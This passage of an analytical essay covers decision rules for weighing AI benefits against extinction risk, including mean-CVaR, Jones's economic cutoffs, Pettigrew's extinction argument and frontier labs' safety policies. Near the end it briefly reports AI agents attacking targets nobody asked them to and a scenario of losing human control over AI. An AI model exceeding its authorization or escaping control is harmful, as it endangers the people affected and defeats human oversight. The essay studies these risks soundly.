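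The total chance of catastrophe is now 10% without AI and 11.8% with it. Both options have a CVaR of −100. Their means are −10 and +32.3, so at λ = 0.9 they score:

- no AI: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−100) = −91
- AI: 0.1 × 32.3 + 0.9 × (−100) = −86.8

The decision-maker who refused AI in a safe world accepts it in a dangerous one, although AI does not reduce the other danger. The next table gives the highest chance of catastrophe from AI that the same decision-maker accepts at different levels of background risk. Someone who maximizes expected value accepts up to 33.3% at every level.

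| Background risk of catastrophe | Highest risk from AI accepted at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 0.5% |
| 4.9% | 20.7% |
| 5% or more | 33.3% |

A little background risk makes the rule stricter, because it pushes successes out of the tail while each additional point of catastrophe still counts 18.1 times. Once the background risk fills the tail, the rule ranks the options only by their means. Adding the same certain amount to every outcome doesn't change the ranking. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) reports that rank-dependent evaluations preserve rankings under such shifts only if utility is linear or exponential, and mean-CVaR uses linear utility.

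A defender of expected utility will say that the reversal makes no sense, because the decision about AI makes no difference if the asteroid strikes, and if it misses, society faces the same choice as before, with the same odds. In practice, a government that used mean-CVaR would also have to know whether the total probability of all other dangers is 4% or 5% before it could judge an AI project.

The rank-dependent reply is that the asteroid changes what declining AI can achieve. Declining guarantees that nothing terrible happens in the safe world, but no choice guarantees that in the dangerous world, so caution achieves less there. People reason this way in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10%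 chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the three sums. Mean-CVaR at λ = 0.9 produces both even if every dollar is worth the same. It values the first pair at $50,000 and $11,000, and the second pair at $1 million and $859,000.

Buchak traces the disagreement to an axiom about trade-offs. Suppose someone would accept $20 less if a coin lands tails in return for $10 more if it lands heads, as long as heads is the worse result for them. Expected utility theory requires them to accept the trade when tails is the worse result too, if the differences in utility are the same. Buchak lets them refuse, and compares this to a view of fairness that allows taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the reverse.

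This reply justifies some sensitivity to background risk, but not the jump in the table. The jump comes from the sharp edge of the 5% tail, and other risk functions avoid it. With r(q) = q²², the decision-maker accepts a 1.8% risk from AI at every level of background risk, because the background risk multiplies the weight on every improvement by the same factor, which cancels. But that function has a serious drawback, since it values a 50% chance of a benefit at less than a millionth of the benefit's size. A more moderate fix would be to average the tail at several levels instead of one. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, use a theorem that a broad class of cautious criteria consists of weighted combinations of such tail averages, so a decision-maker has many alternatives to a single cut at 5%.

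### Plans that society abandons midway

*Risk*, a chapter on decision theory, describes an influential argument for the axioms, that people who violate them will make plainly bad choices when a decision has several stages. The background-risk example shows how. Suppose society is planning today for AI that it could develop in ten years, and there is a 10% chance that a war destroys society first. At λ = 0.9, the plan to develop AI if there is no war scores −86.8 and the plan never to develop it scores −91, so society adopts the first plan. Ten years pass without a war. Developing AI now scores −4.3 and not developing it scores 0, so society abandons its plan, though it has learned only that there was no war, which the plan already allowed for.

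The reversal does harm if preparing for AI lowers every outcome, say by 3 units. The plan then scores −89.8, still better than −91, so society prepares. If the war doesn't come, society refuses to go ahead and ends up with −3 instead of 0. If the war does come, it ends up with −103 instead of −100. Society would have done better in every case by never planning for AI.

A society that foresees this can bind itself to the plan, though governments seldom manage to bind their successors for ten years. Or it can predict that it will refuse and therefore not prepare, which avoids the waste but gives up a plan it prefers today.

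The mathematician Alexander Shapiro proposed in 2009 that the best decision at each stage shouldn't depend on futures that can no longer happen. A nested criterion meets this condition. It scores the last stage first and works backwards, using each stage's score in place of everything that might follow. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) studies this approach for a range of measures, including CVaR. In the war example, the nested method gives development a score of −4.3 if the war hasn't happened. This is worse than the alternative's score of 0, so the method rules out development at that stage and therefore rules out the plan today as well.

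The drawback of consistency is that the score now depends on when information arrives. Suppose the path with a 2% chance of catastrophe includes a test halfway through. The test has a 20% chance of showing that the danger is really 10%, and otherwise it shows that there is none. If society can't stop after a bad result, the test doesn't change the final outcomes or their probabilities. But the nested score at λ = 0.9 still falls from −4.3 to −75.6, because the method takes a tail average of values that already include a tail average. If society can stop after a bad result, the score is +4.

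Nesting can also distort the score upward. Two successive 1% risks score −4.0 when considered together and +0.6 when nested. Advanced AI will probably arrive through many stages of training, testing and release, and there is no natural way to count them. A nested rule could therefore approve or reject the same programme depending on how many stages an analyst divides it into.

### Counting the same caution twice

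Another objection is that the criterion may count risk aversion twice. In expected utility theory, all aversion to risk comes from diminishing returns, as with Alice and her bus ticket. If the people who valued success at +50 have already marked it down for diminishing returns, that value already includes their risk aversion, and a weight on the tail adds more.

Suppose success would be worth +200 if every extra year of healthy life counted equally, but an evaluator records it as +50 because later years add less. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, the path scores +47 with the marked-down value and no weight on the tail, and +91.4 with the full value and λ = 0.9. The evaluator would accept the path with either kind of caution alone, but would reject it with both because the score falls to −4.3.

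Using both is not necessarily a mistake, since Alice and Bob have different reasons and one person can have both. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which measures the risk attitudes of language models, points out that economic models often combine the two in a single parameter although they are conceptually distinct. There is also evidence that diminishing returns don't fully explain aversion to risk. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If diminishing returns were their only reason, they would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one however large the prize.

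Whether λ counts anything twice therefore depends on how the +50 was obtained. Analysts often infer values from the gambles people accept, and those values already include the person's whole attitude to risk, including Bob's kind. Anyone adding a tail weight should instead ask people to compare outcomes without any risk attached, and should be careful with utility functions from economic growth models, which usually have diminishing returns built in.

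A deeper version of the objection holds that the two kinds of caution aren't separate. *What is risk aversion?* argues that attitudes to risk are not wholly distinct from desires, which suggests that they could enter the value scale directly. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who chooses a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species over one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. A comment on his forum version of the argument, *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, replies that her choice can be explained without risk-weighting, because a trip without birds may bring bad feelings of its own. That explanation works for Sheila, but nobody would be left to feel disappointed after extinction. People may hate living under the threat, and an analyst can include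 this feeling in the value of the path, but that harm is much smaller than the extinction that makes people want to weight the tail.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

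| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can raise or lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures fall or rise in proportion. Under expected value, preventing extinction is worth about a billion units, because the happy future adds 100 times as much expected value as the miserable one subtracts.

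Pettigrew then applies the risk function r(q) = q^1.5, which represents moderate caution. With it, Sheila would trade her even chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 35 or so. The happy future now contributes about 3 × 10¹¹ units, and the miserable one subtracts about 1.5 × 10¹². Every step that makes survival more likely also makes the miserable future slightly more likely, and that harm now outweighs the benefit. Under the theory, hastening extinction therefore ranks first, doing nothing second and preventing extinction last. With his figures, mean-CVaR at a tail level of 5% gives the same ranking for any λ above about 0.85.

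This is awkward for anyone who adopted a high λ out of fear of extinction. If a worse future is possible, extinction is no longer the worst outcome, and a high λ starts to count in favour of it. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the result. He expects many readers to take it as a refutation of longtermist values or consequentialist ethics, but he remains undecided.

For risk functions with an exponent of 1.5 or more, the ranking holds at any prior probability of extinction. But if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good as its pleasure alone would make it, a person with an exponent of 1.5 would want to prevent extinction. For a person with an exponent of 1.6, those achievements would have to make the future more than eight times as good.

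Pettigrew also makes a bolder claim, that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. In his example, a climber leading a roped party can't consult the others before a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that anyone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more risk-averse members. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, he concludes that everyone should choose as the cautious donor does.

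Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute this. They think the climber should turn back because continuing would expose people to serious harm without their consent, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's risk function. They also show that following other people's risk attitudes conflicts with impartiality. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences that Allais described. One policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. Another gives each of them a gamble they like less, but both policies have the same chance of producing each pattern of benefits, regardless of who gets which. An impartial official should find the policies equally good, though Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

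Future people raise a further difficulty, because present choices affect who will exist and what they will think of risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent choosing between having a child now and having a different child later. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child is born, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues more generally that no known principle for combining people's risk attitudes works when the choice affects who will exist. Decisions about advanced AI surely affect who will be born, so a government can't set λ simply by averaging the attitudes of everyone concerned.

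These replies don't change the cautious donor's ranking, since she uses her own risk function. Against her, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that people who fear a miserable future should work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, and not on ending humanity. Pettigrew's own figures support them, since the donation that hastens extinction lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000. Any direct effort that lowers it by more does better, without sacrificing the happy future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that nobody could bring about extinction peacefully, and that the wars and weapons it would take might make the miserable future more likely. These arguments seem enough to reject hastening extinction, but they don't restore the case for preventing it. At λ = 0.9, preventing extinction still ranks below doing nothing unless the donor also improves the future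 that survives.

### Giving weight to the best outcomes too

Some theories give extra weight to the best outcomes as well as the worst. Around 1950, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the simplest, a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. He meant it for decisions with unknown probabilities. In the running example, a decision-maker accepts AI if the weight on the best outcome is at least two thirds, whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion or 90%.

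In 2007, Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant provided foundations for a criterion that adds the expected value to this average. A decision-maker who partly trusts the probabilities might give 60% of the weight to the expected value, 30% to the worst outcome and 10% to the best. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, the example path scores

0.6 × 47 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.1 × 50 = +3.2

At 10% the path scores −4, and the cutoff is about 5.6%. Probability matters again, but even a one-in-a-billion catastrophe lowers the path's score by about 45 units, because the worst outcome gets 30% of the weight however unlikely it is.

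Averages over the best and worst 5% avoid that problem. With weights of 0.3 on the mean, 0.6 on CVaR and 0.1 on the average of the best 5%, the path with a 2% risk scores +13.1. But the weight on the best 5% makes the criterion easy to sway with speculative hopes. Suppose an enthusiast persuades the decision-maker that one percentage point of the probability of success belongs to a utopia worth +5,000, a claim at least as hard to check as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The expected value then rises by 49.5 units and the score by about 114.

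Such a criterion also stops being risk-averse. On the path with a 10% risk, it ranks a success with an even chance of +10 or +90 (scored at −40.5) above a success worth +50 (scored at −44.5). Buchak's theory permits this. Her risk function can be convex in some parts and concave in others, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality* notes, and on her account people who care most about the best case are as rational as those who care most about the worst. Easwaran goes further by letting the weight at either end, or both, become infinite. The extreme outcomes then take priority over all others, but an improvement anywhere in the distribution still makes a gamble better, which is not true under the ordinary worst-case rule.

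## How large the upside is in economic models

A criterion that includes the expected value requires a figure for how good success would be. The running example assumes a figure of +50. Economists can derive one by estimating how much income a year of life is worth to people, then weighing faster growth against a risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this for an AI that either speeds up growth enormously or kills everyone. The highest risk he finds acceptable ranges from 1.9% to 95%, depending mostly on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich and on whether AI also lengthens lives.

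Jones studies long-run growth at Stanford. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, he is now on leave and working at the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote his two papers on AI risk before the move.

### From the value of life to a cutoff

A typical estimate puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, while the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. Jones builds this ratio into a utility function, which gives the value of living for a year at consumption c, where today's average is 1 and being dead is worth 0. A parameter γ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. At γ = 2 the function is

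u(c) = 7 − 1/c

With γ = 2, today's consumption gives a utility of 6, doubling it gives 6.5, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives 6.999. Utility never goes above 7, so a person with infinite consumption would be only a sixth better off than the average American is now. Utility has a ceiling for any γ above 1, and at γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5. At γ = 1 the function is 6 + log c, known as log utility, which has no ceiling because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

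In Jones's first model, society can run an AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because 10% growth then just offsets a 1% risk. Under log utility, a year of life reaches that value after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times its starting level and the total risk taken is 33%. At γ = 2, it reaches that value after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk taken is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five times annual consumption, and society should never switch the AI on because a year of life is already worth more than that.

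The second model is closer to the choice in the running example. A planner, meaning an imaginary official who adds up everyone's utility over time, decides once whether to adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With it, consumption grows by 10%, but there is a one-time probability δ that everybody dies at the start. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, of which one point reflects deaths and the other reflects impatience, net of births. At γ = 2, total welfare per person, in years of today's consumption, is

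- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- with AI, if it succeeds: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is greater than 325. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and one that makes consumption infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. These are the highest risks of extinction that the planner accepts:

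| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. In the calculation above, welfare without AI is already 325 out of a possible 350, so more wealth can add at most 25. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the maximum from 350 to 467. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". A person can die of cancer or of an AI catastrophe, and what matters to her is the total risk. Bostrom's cutoff is far higher, at 97%, for the same reason. He counts years of life and assumes that AI could add more than a thousand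 of them.

In the running example, extinction is worth −100 and the world without AI is worth 0, so a cutoff of 4.9% means that success is worth about +5. With deaths halved, success is worth +41. Near-log utility (γ = 1.01) gives +54 for growth alone and about +1,400 for a singularity. The example's assumed value of +50 for success is reasonable for someone who expects large health gains or thinks that more wealth keeps improving life almost without limit. For someone who expects only faster growth and puts γ at 2 or 3, it is at least ten times too high.

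These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. Jones published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, and the figures at γ = 2 may have changed. His slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) summarise the published result for γ = 2 or 3 as a cutoff of "2% or less", which is consistent with the 1.9% cutoff here but not the 4.9%. The slides still give about 25% for γ = 3 with deaths halved, so the contrast between wealth and health remains. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones calls none of his results predictive or prescriptive.

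### How far to trust the gains

Jones deliberately makes a generous assumption about how much AI could raise growth. The United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he estimates that 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe the disagreement among economists. Many models assume that AI only takes over one task after another, in which case its effect on growth looks limited. But if AI can do all the work, including research, output could grow almost as fast as the stock of computing power, at 20–30% a year. They acknowledge that energy, power grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could hold growth back, but assume that enough investment would overcome these obstacles.

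With a ceiling on utility, this dispute matters less than it seems. At γ = 2, permanent growth of 4% gives a cutoff of 2.5% and permanent growth of 30% gives one of 6.3%. (These and the other variations on Jones's figures below are illustrative arithmetic with his formula.)

The health gains deserve more scrutiny because even small ones have a large effect. With 10% growth and γ = 2, cutting deaths by a tenth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 9.7%. If deaths halve only after 20 years, the cutoff is still 22.6%. But Jones assumes that medicine makes no progress without AI. If medicine would have halved deaths anyway, the cutoff for the risky AI drops to 4.3%. In his 2025 slides, Jones suggests reducing the danger by concentrating on narrow AI, including for medical research. To the extent that narrow systems could deliver the cures safely, the cures are not a reason to accept the risk of a general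 one.

The value of γ is also in dispute. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari infers from studies of how the value people put on their lives rises with income that γ should be about 0.3 to 0.8. This is far below the 2 or 3 on which the cautious results depend, and at these lower values utility has no upper bound. In Jones's second model, permanent growth of 10% has infinite value at any γ of 0.8 or less, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

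Relying on the model that far out would be a mistake. The studies compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, whereas a century of 10% growth multiplies consumption about 22,000 times. They give little evidence about whether additional income improves life at all at that level. A function that fits ordinary incomes could flatten out at higher ones. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5, which gives a cutoff of 10.3% for growth alone.

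A model with a single planner and a single γ leaves out differences in how much risk people would accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 10% risk for the same growth, about twice as much as the average person. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than most people.

### Adding a tail weight

Jones's planner maximises expected value, and the world without AI in his model has no extinction risk. His δ* is therefore the expected-value cutoff b / (1 + b) from the running example, and the earlier formulas apply. A tail-only rule with CVaR at 5% multiplies δ* by 0.05. A mean-CVaR planner accepts AI if the effective probability w(p) is at most δ*. In the table below, the expected-value column is Jones's and the rest is illustrative arithmetic.

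| Case | Expected value | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Tail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.095% |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.47% | 0.27% | 0.245% |
| γ = 2, 10% growth, deaths halved | 29.0% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.45% |
| γ = 1.01, 10% growth | 35.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.75% |
| γ = 1.01, 10% growth, deaths halved | 57.2% | 14.4% | 3.2% | 2.86% |
| γ = 1.01, singularity | 93.4% | 86.8% | 34% | 4.67% |

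In the first four rows, putting half the weight on the worst 5% of outcomes cuts the acceptable risk by more than 90%. In the last row, the same weight has little effect. The acceptable chance of extinction is still 86.8%, and it is 34% even at λ = 0.9.

The jump happens because the tail term stops growing once catastrophe fills the tail. At λ = 0.5, each percentage point of real risk adds 10.5 points to the effective probability until the real risk reaches 5% and the effective probability reaches 52.5%. Each further point of real risk adds only half a point. A planner whose δ* is 52.5% therefore accepts a real risk of up to 5%. One whose δ* is 57.2% accepts up to 14.4%, because the extra 4.7 points of effective probability allow another 9.4 points of real risk. A modest disagreement about the benefits can almost triple the acceptable risk if the two values of δ* lie on either side of 52.5%.

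The claim that ordinary deaths and extinction are in the same units also no longer holds under a tail measure, because a tail measure penalises deaths that happen together. Jones notes that many people see the two differently, and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs. Adding λ for this reason would add to the caution that γ already builds in.

### When benefits have no ceiling

In the singularity case with γ at 1 or below, success is infinitely valuable and Jones's cutoff is 100%. A mean-CVaR planner has the same cutoff at every λ below 1, because any share of an infinite mean outweighs any finite loss in the tail. At λ = 1 the planner refuses every risk of 5% or more, so no weight gives a cutoff in between. The same choice arises if benefits are finite but have no upper limit.

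The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas study a more general form of this problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine someone who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps making offers that change the years and the probability by the same factors. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of living 10^50,000 years and is practically certain to die at once.

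Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast enough. A timid theory implies that it is sometimes permissible to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

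Mean-CVaR ranks options by a single score, which rules out the last route. The rule is reckless for any λ below 1. With λ at 0.5 or 0.9, for example, a person accepts all 50,000 trades, because once the chance of immediate death passes 5%, CVaR stays at zero and no longer affects the choice, while the mean keeps growing almost tenfold with each trade. With λ = 1, only the tail counts, and the rule is timid. The person accepts 51 trades but would refuse the 52nd, which lowers the chance of survival from 95.03% to 94.93%, even if it multiplied the prize by a trillion.

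The tail weight λ gives little protection against speculative hopes. It raises the value a utopia must have to justify a gamble, but someone who claims a huge value without evidence can as easily claim one ten times larger. Suppose a society can choose between a certain gain of 50 units and a one-in-a-billion chance of a utopia, with 0 otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble if the utopia is worth more than 50 billion units. The utopia has to be worth more than 100 billion at λ = 0.5, and more than 500 billion at λ = 0.9.

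The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that people should accept such gambles, strange as they look. One of his arguments is the chain of trades. He reasons that a vastly larger prize makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning, so each trade is an improvement and the last ticket is better than the first. He also argues that if the total value of the world has a ceiling, a person's decision can depend on unrelated facts, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because they affect how close the total is to the ceiling. The mean-CVaR society had the same kind of problem when background risk changed its decision about AI.

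A ceiling on the value of success is still the obvious remedy, because it limits what an enthusiast can claim. Suppose no success can be worth more than +1,000, ten times as good as extinction is bad. The highest acceptable risk is then 91% under expected value, 82% at λ = 0.5 and 9.1% at λ = 0.9, so the weight on the tail matters again. The drawback is timidity, since gains beyond the ceiling count for nothing, but that seems easier to accept than the devil's last ticket.

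Jones's ceiling limits how well one person can live in one year, but not the total value of the future. When he lowers the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% at γ = 2, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves deaths, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the planner adds up many more years of life with almost no discount. Population growth can also raise the acceptable risk. In harsimony's version of the model, an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year increases it from 30% to 52%, while strongly diminishing returns to population cut it to 8%. To rule out reckless gambles, a ceiling therefore has to cover the number of people and the length of their lives as well as their wealth.

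### Paying to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should pay to make the technology safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

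Jones's model starts with a 1% risk of extinction that strikes after ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would bring it down to 0.75%. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, even though the model gives no weight to future generations. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The best share of GDP to spend averaged about 8%, but in a third of the draws it was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to about 21%. Putting a weight of one half on the tail would raise the best spending further while the risk stays below 5%, because each percentage point of risk removed would count 10.5 times and the certain cost only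 once.

Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic's deaths and the cost of fighting it were clear, but it is much less clear how AI would cause a catastrophe or what safety spending would achieve. Most proposed safety measures also affect how AI is developed, so a safety budget is hard to separate from the decision about development.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about spending with their own model. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may refuse to develop AI if some of the risk can't be removed. If utility has no ceiling, the planner may accept the risk but would still spend a great deal to lower it. The size of the benefit therefore matters much more in deciding whether to build AI than in deciding whether to make it safer, since a society that expects more from AI also has more to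 lose from extinction.

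## Safety rules that leave benefits out, and the reasons for them

Economists can weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction, but for now AI companies largely decide which systems to build and release. Their published safety rules differ in whether they consider benefits at all.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic takes benefits into account when it assesses risks. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether Anthropic believes that the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits". The policy doesn't quantify the risks or the benefits, or specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic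 harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", and it made no exception for large benefits.

Anthropic says the new approach is a response to competition. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The company may therefore argue from marginal risk, meaning that its own systems add relatively little to the dangers posed by other developers' systems. This amounts to comparing AI development with a risky status quo, and it fails when every developer does it. Suppose five developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that if any one of them stopped, the others would take over its customers and the chance would stay at 10%. Each could truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero.

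Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this reasoning. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

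Other parts of the policy limit risk without mentioning benefits. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It recommends that the whole industry make the same kind of argument. So Anthropic's ideal seems to be a limit on risk, but it won't follow that limit alone while its rivals ignore it.

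OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI tests its models against them. It may not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. OpenAI expects the same abilities to bring benefits, including cures and better cyberdefence, but the thresholds don't depend on how large those benefits are.

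Expected benefits could still influence how advisers interpret the word "sufficiently". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". An adviser who expects the model to cure diseases may accept more remaining risk than one who expects a slightly better chatbot, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

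OpenAI has since had to apply the rule. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical-level model, for cybersecurity, and required stronger safeguards. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required each model to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. It was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

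Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, which *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes as triggers for stricter safety requirements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. This doesn't settle whether a benefit can justify a risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step called the "systemic risk acceptance determination", but that name doesn't settle the question either, since people may accept a risk because it is small or because it is worth taking.

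These rules depend on what a model can do, what harm could follow and whether the safeguards are good enough. None is a CVaR rule, because none has a company average its outcomes over the worst 5% of the probability. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to the surplus-invariant tests for banks, which consider only losses.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Proposals to slow AI down make it easier to see what we would give up by limiting risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two main concerns, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, are that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI and that a swarm of AI agents has carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in the companies, an agreement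 among leading companies to limit the rate of progress, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown could allow another year or two for alignment, testing and research into how models work internally.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed several rules for pacing AI development. Under one of them, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each leading company creates, and no company could exceed a fixed level, for example 1% a month. The group also worries about delay, because it estimates that a rival country would need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

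The economist Li Gan studies whether a regulator can keep danger and delay within limits at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines a ceiling on the monthly hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) with a limit on how late each stage of development may arrive. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that also protects against later models:

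hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Without new safety knowledge, a slowdown adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Whether a slowdown helps depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

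Gan's numbers come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Computing power doubles every six months. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% combined, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late.

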